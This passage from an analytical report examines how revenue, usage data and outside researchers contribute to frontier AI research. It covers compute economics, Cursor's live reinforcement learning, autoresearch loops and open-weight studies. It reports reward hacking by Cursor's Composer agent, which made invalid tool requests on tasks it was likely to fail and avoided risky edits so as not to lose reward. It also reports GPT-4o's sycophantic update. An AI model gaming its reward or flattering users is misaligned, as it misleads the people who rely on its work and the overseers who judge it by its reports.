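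Moving compute from research to customers helps research if the revenue buys enough compute later to make up for the delay. If a developer moves $1 of compute from its researchers to customers at a gross margin of $m$, it earns $1/(1-m)$ dollars, which is about $1.67 at Anthropic's 2025 margin of 40%. If it spends all of that on compute for research, its researchers give up $1 of compute now and get $1.67 of compute later. This helps them if compute later is worth more than 60% as much to them as compute now, or in general more than $1-m$ times as much.

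The result therefore depends heavily on the length of the wait. Suppose research compute loses half its value with each year of delay, because rivals make the same discoveries first. After six months it keeps 71% of its value, so serving customers helps. After 18 months it keeps only 35%, and the developer would have done better to leave the chips with its researchers. Falling chip prices would improve the result, since the $1.67 would buy more. Salaries and fees to cloud companies would worsen it, because they leave less money for research.

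A higher margin allows a longer wait. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its entire compute bill. Even if every chip had been serving customers, each dollar of compute would have earned $2.08, lowering the threshold from 60% to 48%. This suggests a gross margin of at least 52%. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated 44% for that quarter, though costs other than compute could explain the difference.

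All of this assumes that the developer cannot get more chips. Over a year or two, it can order enough for both research and serving customers. Customers then pay for the chips that serve them and, at a 40% margin, contribute another 67 cents towards research for each dollar of serving compute. Sales may also attract investors. In 2025, Anthropic spent $1.52 on research compute for each dollar it spent on serving. If investors would have stayed away without customers, at most that full $1.52 could be credited to customers.

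Extra revenue buys less compute when the whole industry is short of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand, so some of the developers' extra revenue would go toward higher prices. A single developer can still get more compute by outbidding other kinds of users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI.

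Some serving also takes no compute away from research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch notes in its documentation that a developer may be unable to move such compute into research. This kind of serving accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

A developer's own AI coding agents also compete with experiments for compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An internal-use limit would free some of that compute, which the developer could then use for experiments or for customers. A rule that reserved a minimum share of compute for outside customers would take that choice away, even when their revenue would take too long to pay for new compute to make up for the lost research.

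### Developers with other income

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their chips from parent companies that earn most of their money from other products, above all advertising. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's lab 1 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, partly because it is hard to say which of Google's and Meta's chips count as frontier AI. Meta's lab nevertheless seems to have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic without depending on model sales to pay for it. Big Technology describes the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX as insensitive to profit.

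Revenue from a public model matters much less to the research budget of a company with another large source of income. If a government stopped Meta from offering its models to anyone outside the company, Meta would lose some income but keep its advertising business. Its AI lab would still have to compete for chips with the systems that choose which adverts people see, and may have more trouble getting chips if it has no product.

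Google also makes money from other developers' models. Anthropic has committed to paying Google at least $114.5 billion for compute by 2033, and Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic. So when a bank pays for Claude, some of the money reaches the company that funds Google DeepMind. However, DeepMind can't use the chips Google rents to Anthropic, so the same displacement occurs between two companies. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, also rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

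Even the largest companies may soon need outside money for their chips. Epoch projected in June that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion when Anthropic published its prospectus. But Meta can repay its lenders from the profits of its whole business, while Anthropic has to rely mainly on income from Claude.

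### Why a developer might keep a model to itself

Big Technology's case for keeping the best model private depends on the size of a developer's lead. A developer far ahead can charge a high price for access to its model. If several developers are level, competition drives that price down, and finished products earn more than access. Withholding the model may be most profitable for a developer with a narrow lead, because rivals then can't match its products. Big Technology places OpenAI and Anthropic in this position.

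The shortage of chips gives a developer another reason to keep a model for its own staff. If an hour of running the model speeds up the developer's research more than a customer's payment for that hour could, the developer gains by giving the hour to its staff. This becomes more likely as models get better at research and as the wait for new chips grows longer. An internal-use limit would remove this reason. A model that staff may not use helps the developer's research only through customers' payments and what the developer learns from how customers use it, so the limit could make developers more eager to release.

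Withholding a model would be expensive, though. Sales through cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of its large customers have no long-term contract (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026) and could move to a rival that still sold its best model. But more than half of the customers that spend at least $100,000 a year use at least one of Anthropic's own applications as well as direct access to its models, so the company might keep some of them by selling applications alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected withholding the best models, saying that he wants everyone to have access to them and fears the concentration of power.

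### Funding without a public product

If Anthropic stopped selling Claude but kept doing research, its researchers would be better off at first, because they could run experiments on every chip that had been serving customers. The company could also pay its staff and its commitments for the next year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought the total to roughly $211 billion, while about $70 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of the following September.

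If Anthropic stopped sales, it would later run short of money. It has to pay about $447.5 billion before December 2030, and its savings would cover less than half of that, even before paying salaries. It might rent out some of the chips, as SpaceX does, or renegotiate, but many of the contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Stopping sales could therefore speed up research for a year or two and then force deep cuts, unless investors provided more money.

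The weakest point in the argument that customers matter is whether investors would pay for the compute without them. Investors have paid for research before there were many customers. Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023 and spent $433 million on compute, so investors must have covered at least nine tenths of that spending. At that scale, they were willing to pay for a company's prospects alone. Anthropic's compute bill is now nearly a hundred times larger, and the case for investing in it depends much more on sales. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May made sense only if the company reached annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030.

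A developer could still raise money by promising to sell something later. Investors care about future profits, so a company that showed them a remarkable private model might persuade them to wait. Research funding would then depend less on public release, but investors would still expect a product eventually. Funding would not depend on release at all only if the developer could earn enough in some other way, as Google and Meta do, or if a government paid.

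Investor money can also give a developer more freedom to slow down. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary over training and deploying its models and would not give in to business pressure. With $211 billion in hand, Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months, but its existing spending commitments would make a delay of several years much harder to pay for.

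To measure how much investors' funding depends on the models themselves, Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a developer's whole budget, including what it raises from investors, as the output in their model. They also ask for credible estimates of how the cost of borrowing or selling shares changes when a developer's models improve. Those estimates would not separate the effect of selling a better model from the effect of having one. Researchers could begin to do so by comparing share prices and interest rates after a public release with those after a developer announces a model it does not intend to sell.

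## Training on usage data and customer feedback

Customers' use of a model also creates records that developers can use to improve the next one, even if none of the customers' money funds research. Only some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but all of them make requests, keep some answers and discard others.

According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects the prompts and files people submit, the model's answers and thinking steps, crash reports, and logs of how people's apps and browsers interact with the service. A coding product can also record what people do with an answer. GitHub says that its coding assistant, Copilot, may collect the suggestions that programmers accept or modify, along with the surrounding code. A coding agent's log is longer and can contain every file the agent opened, every command it ran, the errors it encountered, and the points where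 the user stepped in.

### From a log to training data

Companies first try to remove personal information. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and Google disconnects chats from people's accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. The companies say much less about how they choose which sessions to learn from. That is probably harder, because a user who stops replying may have got what they wanted or given up.

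A developer can use one good session in several ways. In the earlier example of the programmer with a failing program, the rejected and accepted repairs make a pair, which is preference data. The developer can also turn the acceptance into a number and use it directly as a reward. The broken program and its tests can become a practice task that the next model attempts thousands of times without a user. If many people run into the same failure, engineers can record it and write a test for it. Google also has human reviewers read some chats, mark poor answers and suggest better ones for its models to learn from.

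OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains where usage data and customer feedback enter training. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal is whether users like an answer, and others might be whether it is correct or safe.

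### How one comparison trains a reward model

Users cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score, $r$. A standard formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

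Suppose a programmer sees two repairs for a failing program. Repair A fixes the cause, and repair B only hides the error message. The reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5, so it predicts a 38% chance that the programmer will prefer A, but the programmer chooses A.

Training then moves the scores in proportion to the error, which is 1 − 0.38, or 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, A's score rises by 0.31 to 1.31 and B's falls by 0.31 to 1.19. The predicted chance of choosing A is now 53%. If the reward model had already predicted 95%, the same choice would have moved each score by only 0.025. In practice, training changes the reward model's weights rather than the two scores, so one person's choice also moves the scores of similar answers, including ones that nobody has rated.

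The same arithmetic can make a model consistently do what only a modest majority of users prefer. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one, the flattering answer scores about 0.4 higher. A model trained only to get the highest score would flatter everyone, including the 40% who preferred bluntness. Developers can reduce this effect by adding other reward signals or by penalising large changes from the original model.

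### Training on live users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on its users' behaviour. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers press Tab to accept a suggestion, and Cursor uses that response as the reward, so it needs no separate model of what people prefer.

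In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, or $p - 0.25$. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing if the chance of acceptance is 40%, but not if it is 10%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

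The method needs fresh data from the version of the model that Cursor is about to update. Cursor has to release each version to users before it can compute the next update, so the training would stop without public use. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the change came from no longer showing suggestions that users would have rejected. This makes the editor less distracting, but it is weak evidence that the model became better at programming.

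The labels are also crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same idea that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer stops to answer the phone.

In March 2026 Cursor extended live training to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle turns billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) from user sessions into reward signals. Cursor then updates all the model's weights, tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor trains on real sessions because a simulated coding environment reproduces users much less faithfully than it reproduces their computers.

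Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no margins of error and does not say how many cycles produced these gains. The gains are modest but could add up if the process kept working several times a day.

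Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, Composer would have written less and less code.

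Cursor could complete more than sixty cycles of this loop during Anthropic's 14-day wait. But each cycle adjusts an existing model, while a new generation still needs the chips and experiments described earlier. According to Cursor's account of its Tab model, most developers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, then release a new model every few months.

### When users approve of a worse model

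On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the model more sycophantic.

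The case is good evidence that ratings can push a model in a bad direction, but OpenAI did not measure how much they contributed. Changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have played a part, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The checks before release missed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem. The problem became clear within two days of wider use. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

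ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when GPT‑4o became sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users had helped train the sycophancy into the model, and OpenAI then learned from their use of it what to fix. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. A developer can learn from public use in this way without training on anyone's conversations.

### Who may train on what

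The three largest sellers of frontier models treat personal customers very differently from business customers. The table gives their main rules, which come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's privacy pages for its Gemini apps and Workspace office software.

| Developer | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
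|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on content unless the user opts out or uses a temporary chat | No training by default, including on API use; customers can opt in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it; incognito chats excluded | The consumer permission does not cover business products or the API |
| Google | May train on activity while the "Keep Activity" setting is on; temporary chats excluded | No training on Workspace customers' data without permission |

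The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let Google use what developers submit through the free service to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. ConductAtlas, which tracks online terms, reports that paid use is exempt.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* asked existing users with personal accounts to decide by 8 October 2025 whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. They had to make a choice to keep using Claude. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through those accounts. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and normally for 30 days if not. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who later withdraws permission cannot remove data from models that Anthropic has already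 trained.

When a user rates a response, the company can collect much more than the rating. Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If someone who has turned off Keep Activity sends feedback about a Gemini answer, Google also collects that person's last 24 hours of chats.

Coding assistants follow the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub began training on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users on 24 April 2026 unless they opted out, but excluded Business and Enterprise customers. The data includes prompts, code snippets, file names and project structure, and GitHub may share it with its parent company, Microsoft.

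These exclusions weaken the link between revenue and data. Much of the business use that pays for Anthropic's chips produces no training data. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, data grows in step with output, but a developer could double its business sales and gain very little usage data. Businesses can still help developers find faults. OpenAI lets API customers share their own tests and feedback, and Google uses ratings from Workspace customers to spot trends and fix bugs but doesn't train the models behind Workspace on those ratings.

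The terms also matter only if companies follow them, and a setting may cover less than users expect. An independent researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceX's AI unit, uploaded users' entire projects to the company's cloud storage, including a file the researcher had told it not to open. Opting out of training did not stop the uploads, because the setting controlled how the company used the data, not whether it was uploaded. Playtech's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud* reports that the company disabled the uploads and that Elon Musk promised to delete the files, though no independent audit had confirmed it. The finding does not establish that the company trained on the uploaded projects.

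### How much the data is worth

SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor in August 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. When the two companies announced their partnership in April, SpaceX said it wanted to combine Cursor's reach among expert software engineers with its own training supercomputer, according to a statement quoted in iDNES.cz's *Musk rozšiřuje své portfolio*. The companies have since built Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 together. But the price also covered a popular product, its revenue and a skilled team, so it is weak evidence of what the usage logs alone are worth. The logs also bring legal complications. Before the deal closed, Cursor staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

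GitHub offers more direct evidence that real usage data adds something to public code and hand-written examples. It trained Copilot on interaction data from Microsoft employees and found that programmers then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, though it gave no figures. Because this data came from employees, a company with thousands of programmers can collect some of the same data without any customers.

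Developers also have alternatives to usage data. They can pay experts to write problems with carefully checked solutions, or generate tasks automatically. For example, a developer can take a working program with good tests, delete one feature and have a model rebuild it. The tests grade every attempt, so the model can practise as often as the developer can afford. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, even though it had live users to learn from. Synthetic tasks have their own loopholes. For example, a model may recover the deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it.

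Composer 2.5 is competitive with much more expensive products. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a cost of $0.44 per task on one outside index, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Cursor also changed the synthetic tasks and other parts of training, so these results don't show that usage data was the cause.

Usage data is hardest to replace when a task's difficulty comes mainly from the user. Real customers write vague requests, change their minds and work with messy code, and a developer can learn from their logs which of these situations its models handle badly. For a mathematical proof or a program with thorough tests, an automatic check gives a more reliable reward than a user's approval, because an edit the user accepts can contain a bug that nobody has noticed yet.

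Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the elasticity of capability to usage data. Cunningham and colleagues list the elasticity for data of all kinds among those that researchers still need to estimate. They cite a warning that a shortage of good data could hold back AI capabilities, and Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have.

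In the earlier invented example, a complete limit on internal use left capabilities growing about 2.1 times as fast as they would without any loops, and data supplied 0.10 of the remaining 0.52. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a ban on training on customer data as part of a wider package. If usage data accounted for a fifth of the data term, and purchased and synthetic data for the rest, this ban would lower the multiple from 2.1 to 2.0. If usage data accounted for the whole term, the multiple would fall to 1.7. Usage data would matter much more only if capabilities, or revenue, responded more strongly to data than the example assumes.

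### Which records help with AI research

Most chatbot conversations have little to do with AI research. Training on them may make the next model more pleasant or better at writing letters, which helps research mainly by increasing sales. Logs from coding agents are the most likely to help research directly, because much of AI research consists of writing and fixing code. When Anthropic asked for permission to train on data from personal accounts, it said that debugging sessions offer "valuable signals" for future models on similar coding tasks, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*.

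A student whose small language model stops improving halfway through training might ask a coding agent to find out why, reject two wrong diagnoses, and confirm that the third fix works. The session log would then contain a realistic research-engineering problem with a tested solution. The agent's developer could turn it into a practice task and have its next model attempt it thousands of times.

But such logs are probably scarce. Companies that train large models have good reason to use business accounts, which developers exclude from training by default. The available sessions will therefore come disproportionately from students, hobbyists and freelancers working on a small scale. Safeguards can reduce the supply further. For example, Claude Fable 5's sessions on training frontier models record an older model's performance rather than Fable 5's.

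The feedback is also more useful for some parts of research than for others. Composer's users can usually judge whether an edit works and respond within an hour. A researcher may need weeks to find out whether an experiment was worth running, and the answer may never appear in the usage data. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. For now, usage data probably does more to improve the coding that models already do well than to improve how they choose experiments.

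The most useful logs for training a model to do AI research would come from the developer's own researchers, who work on frontier models and eventually learn which experiments worked. If an internal-use limit kept those researchers from using the newest model, the developer would not get these logs. Customers' coding sessions would then be its main record of how the model performs on work resembling AI research, so it would have a stronger reason to collect them.

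## Academic and open-source researchers who do AI research with released models

When a student uses a coding agent to repair a failing training run, the agent's developer may get a useful log, and the student gets a working fix. If the student publishes the fix, any developer can adopt it, even one that doesn't allow its own staff to use the model that helped find it.

Researchers at universities, small companies and open-source projects often use a released model as an assistant that searches papers, writes training code and runs experiments. A paid account is enough for this. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model, study how it works inside or test a faster way of running it. They often publish the resulting code and models for others to build on.

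### How research papers use open and closed models

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied what researchers do with model weights that they could not do without them. All three work at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and searched a large database for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family, 557 in all. Of these, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. A few papers count twice because they used more than one family.

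| Use of the weights | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a finished model further, usually on a small dataset for one task | 67% |
| Examination | Study a model's parameters and internal processes | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware | 27% |
| Other modification | Change a model in another way, for example to handle longer texts | 16% |
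| Continued pretraining | Train a model further on a large, general dataset | 8% |
| Combination | Merge models, or connect a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how well models run on particular devices | 1% |

Some of this work reduces the computing resources needed to adapt or run models. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a new task without changing most of its parameters. Their paper has more than 4,000 citations. Another team wrote software that ran compressed versions of several open-weight models efficiently on two smartphones.

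For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, mostly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found 137 that used them. In nearly all of these, researchers only prompted the models and studied or used the answers. Prompting can still contribute to AI research. One team used GPT-4 to produce training data consisting of more than a million ratings and comments on model answers, which would otherwise have required a great deal of human work. Eight papers fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's API, but the API limited training data to 512 megabytes and did not let researchers see what had changed inside the model.

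Nearly 90% of the papers that needed model weights had an author at a university, and about half had an author at a company. Companies publish less of their research, so the sample probably understates their share.

The study is good evidence that open weights allow kinds of research that an API does not, but much weaker evidence about how often people use released models as assistants. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, when agents could do much less research work than now, and researchers who had Claude write their training code would rarely mention it in the title or abstract.

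### Automated experiments on small models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then working independently, published a system called autoresearch. It gives a coding agent one file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts unseen text. The system keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, and the agent reads the record of earlier experiments before choosing the next.

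*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, during which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes cut the training time of a larger, but still fairly small, model by 11%. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an 11% cut equals five to six weeks of progress. Two more days would probably have yielded less, since the agent would already have found the easier improvements, as happened in METR's similar experiment.

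The agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so the model was not improving itself. Karpathy still predicted that every frontier developer would adopt the method, testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ones at larger scales. Critics replied that he had mostly rediscovered AutoML, a set of older techniques for tuning models automatically, which Google and Microsoft had used for years. Karpathy answered that an AI agent can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments, while the older methods were far more restricted.

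A later test supports him on this point. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned Karpathy's code into nine tasks. The goal of each task was to reduce one quantity, such as the number of parameters or the training time, as much as possible while keeping the model's predictions above a minimum quality. The researchers, at the University of California San Diego and Adobe, tested two released models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each search could run 100 experiments of up to ten minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 17 hours of training in total.

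They also tried a conventional tuning method, which could adjust a fixed list of settings but not rewrite the code. The table compares its result with the best result among six agent systems running on Opus 5.

| Cost to reduce | Starting program | Conventional tuning | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 13.2 million |
| Training data used | 399 million tokens | 388 million tokens | 152 million tokens |
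| Training time | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Peak training memory | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.4 GiB |

The minimum quality was slightly below that of the starting program, which explains a little of the improvement. No single system achieved all four of the best results, and the gains could not simply be added together to produce a small, fast model that also needed little data. The researchers' own simple method, which tries one change at a time, came second overall with both models, so an elaborate system is not essential.

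Chen and colleagues then gave the ideas from these searches to an agent that tried to make a model's predictions as good as possible. They trained the resulting model for an hour, six times as long as in the original searches. It was about the same size as the reference model and needed 2% fewer bits to encode unseen text. The ideas therefore still helped in a somewhat longer run, but the gain was modest and the run was still tiny by frontier standards.

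Many of the ideas also resembled existing research. For example, when the agents had to reduce the number of parameters, they reused one block of the network several times, a design researchers already call a looped Transformer. Rediscovering a published method gives a frontier developer nothing new, although some of the agents' versions worked differently from the published ones.

Other groups have used similar loops. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved all three training programs they started from. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applies the loop to software that matches transcripts of Quran recitation to verses. According to the paper, the method suits any task that a computer can score quickly, so much of the effort that outsiders put into such loops will be unrelated to building better AI models.

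The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that gains on a single score will lead to much progress at the frontier. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a model can become better at predicting text without becoming more useful to people, and that the best researchers are valuable because they get many ideas to work together. He also recalls that AutoML caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

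### Research questions without an automatic score

Karpathy's loop works only if a computer can judge each attempt within minutes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using two questions that other researchers had answered in papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data.

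For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, more for chips, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who had already worked on the question then graded the paper. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

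The agents mostly failed because of poor judgement. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas would work. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

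Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But they objected to basic faults, such as drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests, so bias is unlikely to explain the low scores. Anonymous peer review was more favourable in 2025, when one of three AI-written papers scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. However, such reviews are unreliable. When one major conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

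These results are less discouraging for outside researchers than for anyone hoping to automate research completely. A doctoral student can choose the question, recognise a dead end and leave the programming to an agent. Most university groups cannot afford a team of engineers, so this help could make a bigger difference to them than to a frontier developer that already employs hundreds. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If frontier development is mostly a matter of improving well-defined scores, the agents' engineering skills matter more than their poor judgement.

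### How outside methods reach frontier developers

Developers have long built their models with other people's methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 techniques used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. DeepSeek itself developed only 5 of the 17 techniques listed for DeepSeek-V3. The true share is probably lower, because companies are more likely to cite their own work. But many of the other techniques came from large companies. Google researchers, for example, invented the Transformer, the network design that most language models use.

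FlashAttention is a clearer example of academic work reaching large developers. To process a text, a language model repeatedly compares its tokens with one another. The standard method stores a huge table of these comparisons in the chip's slower memory. In 2022, university researchers found a way to work through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, so the chip never stores the whole table. Miller and colleagues describe how the researchers modified GPT-2, which OpenAI had released three years earlier, to show that this method let models train and run faster on longer texts.

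The method produces mathematically the same answer as the standard one, so a developer can adopt it without worrying that it will make a large model worse. Barnett's estimate of the hardware works out to about eight A100 chips, which many university groups could rent. People devised the method and used GPT-2 to test it. There is no comparably well-documented case of a frontier developer adopting a method that an outsider's AI agent discovered. Such cases would be hard to spot, because the developers of closed models rarely describe how they train them.

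A company can gain a research method by hiring the person who developed it, even if nobody there reads the paper. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, two months after publishing autoresearch. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he was to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. Fortune (2026) describes the new job as more or less teaching his method.

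It is hard to tell how much difference this made. Anthropic already used Claude for research and would probably have built something similar anyway. A strict internal-use limit would also stop the new team from running the loop with Claude, though its members could still use what they learned from earlier experiments. Acquisitions work similarly, as when SpaceX gained Cursor's engineers along with its product.

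### What has changed since GPT-3

The models that followed GPT-3 are an earlier example of how open weights affected frontier development. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020 and published many of its training settings, but did not release the weights. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, wanted to build an open equivalent. It lacked the resources to search for good settings at that size, so it based its own on GPT-3's. It still spent more than a year on the code before releasing a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. In May, Meta released OPT-175B, which was about as large as GPT-3 and was trained partly on a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled.

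By then, Google and DeepMind had trained better models with their own code and data. The open models let many more people try prompts, fine-tune models for particular tasks and study their behaviour. This helped applications but did little to help the leading developers build something better than GPT-3, because that mainly took more chips, more data and engineers who could make large training runs work.

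Open-weight models took about two years to match GPT-3, while the average lag today is about four months. Released models can also now do research work that GPT-3 could not. In 2022, a researcher could study an open model or build with it, but could not have it run 700 experiments over a weekend.

Outsiders may also be working on more relevant problems than they were then. Much recent progress has come from training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Barnett suggests that research on these later stages may need less compute, though this could change as developers spend more on them. Fine-tuning, the most common use of open weights in CSET's sample, also happens after pretraining.

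Developers have become more secretive about how they train their models. EleutherAI could copy GPT-3's settings because OpenAI had published them, but Anthropic has not published a similar description of how it trained Claude Opus 5. Outsiders may spend months on a problem that a frontier developer has already solved in private, and their work would then help other outsiders catch up without advancing the frontier.

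### Small experiments and large training runs

A new method may be of little use to a frontier developer if it works only on small models. To test how much this matters, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Together, these improvements made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than 100 times at small scale, far below the gain of about 22,000 times that earlier research had estimated for language-model training between 2012 and 2023.

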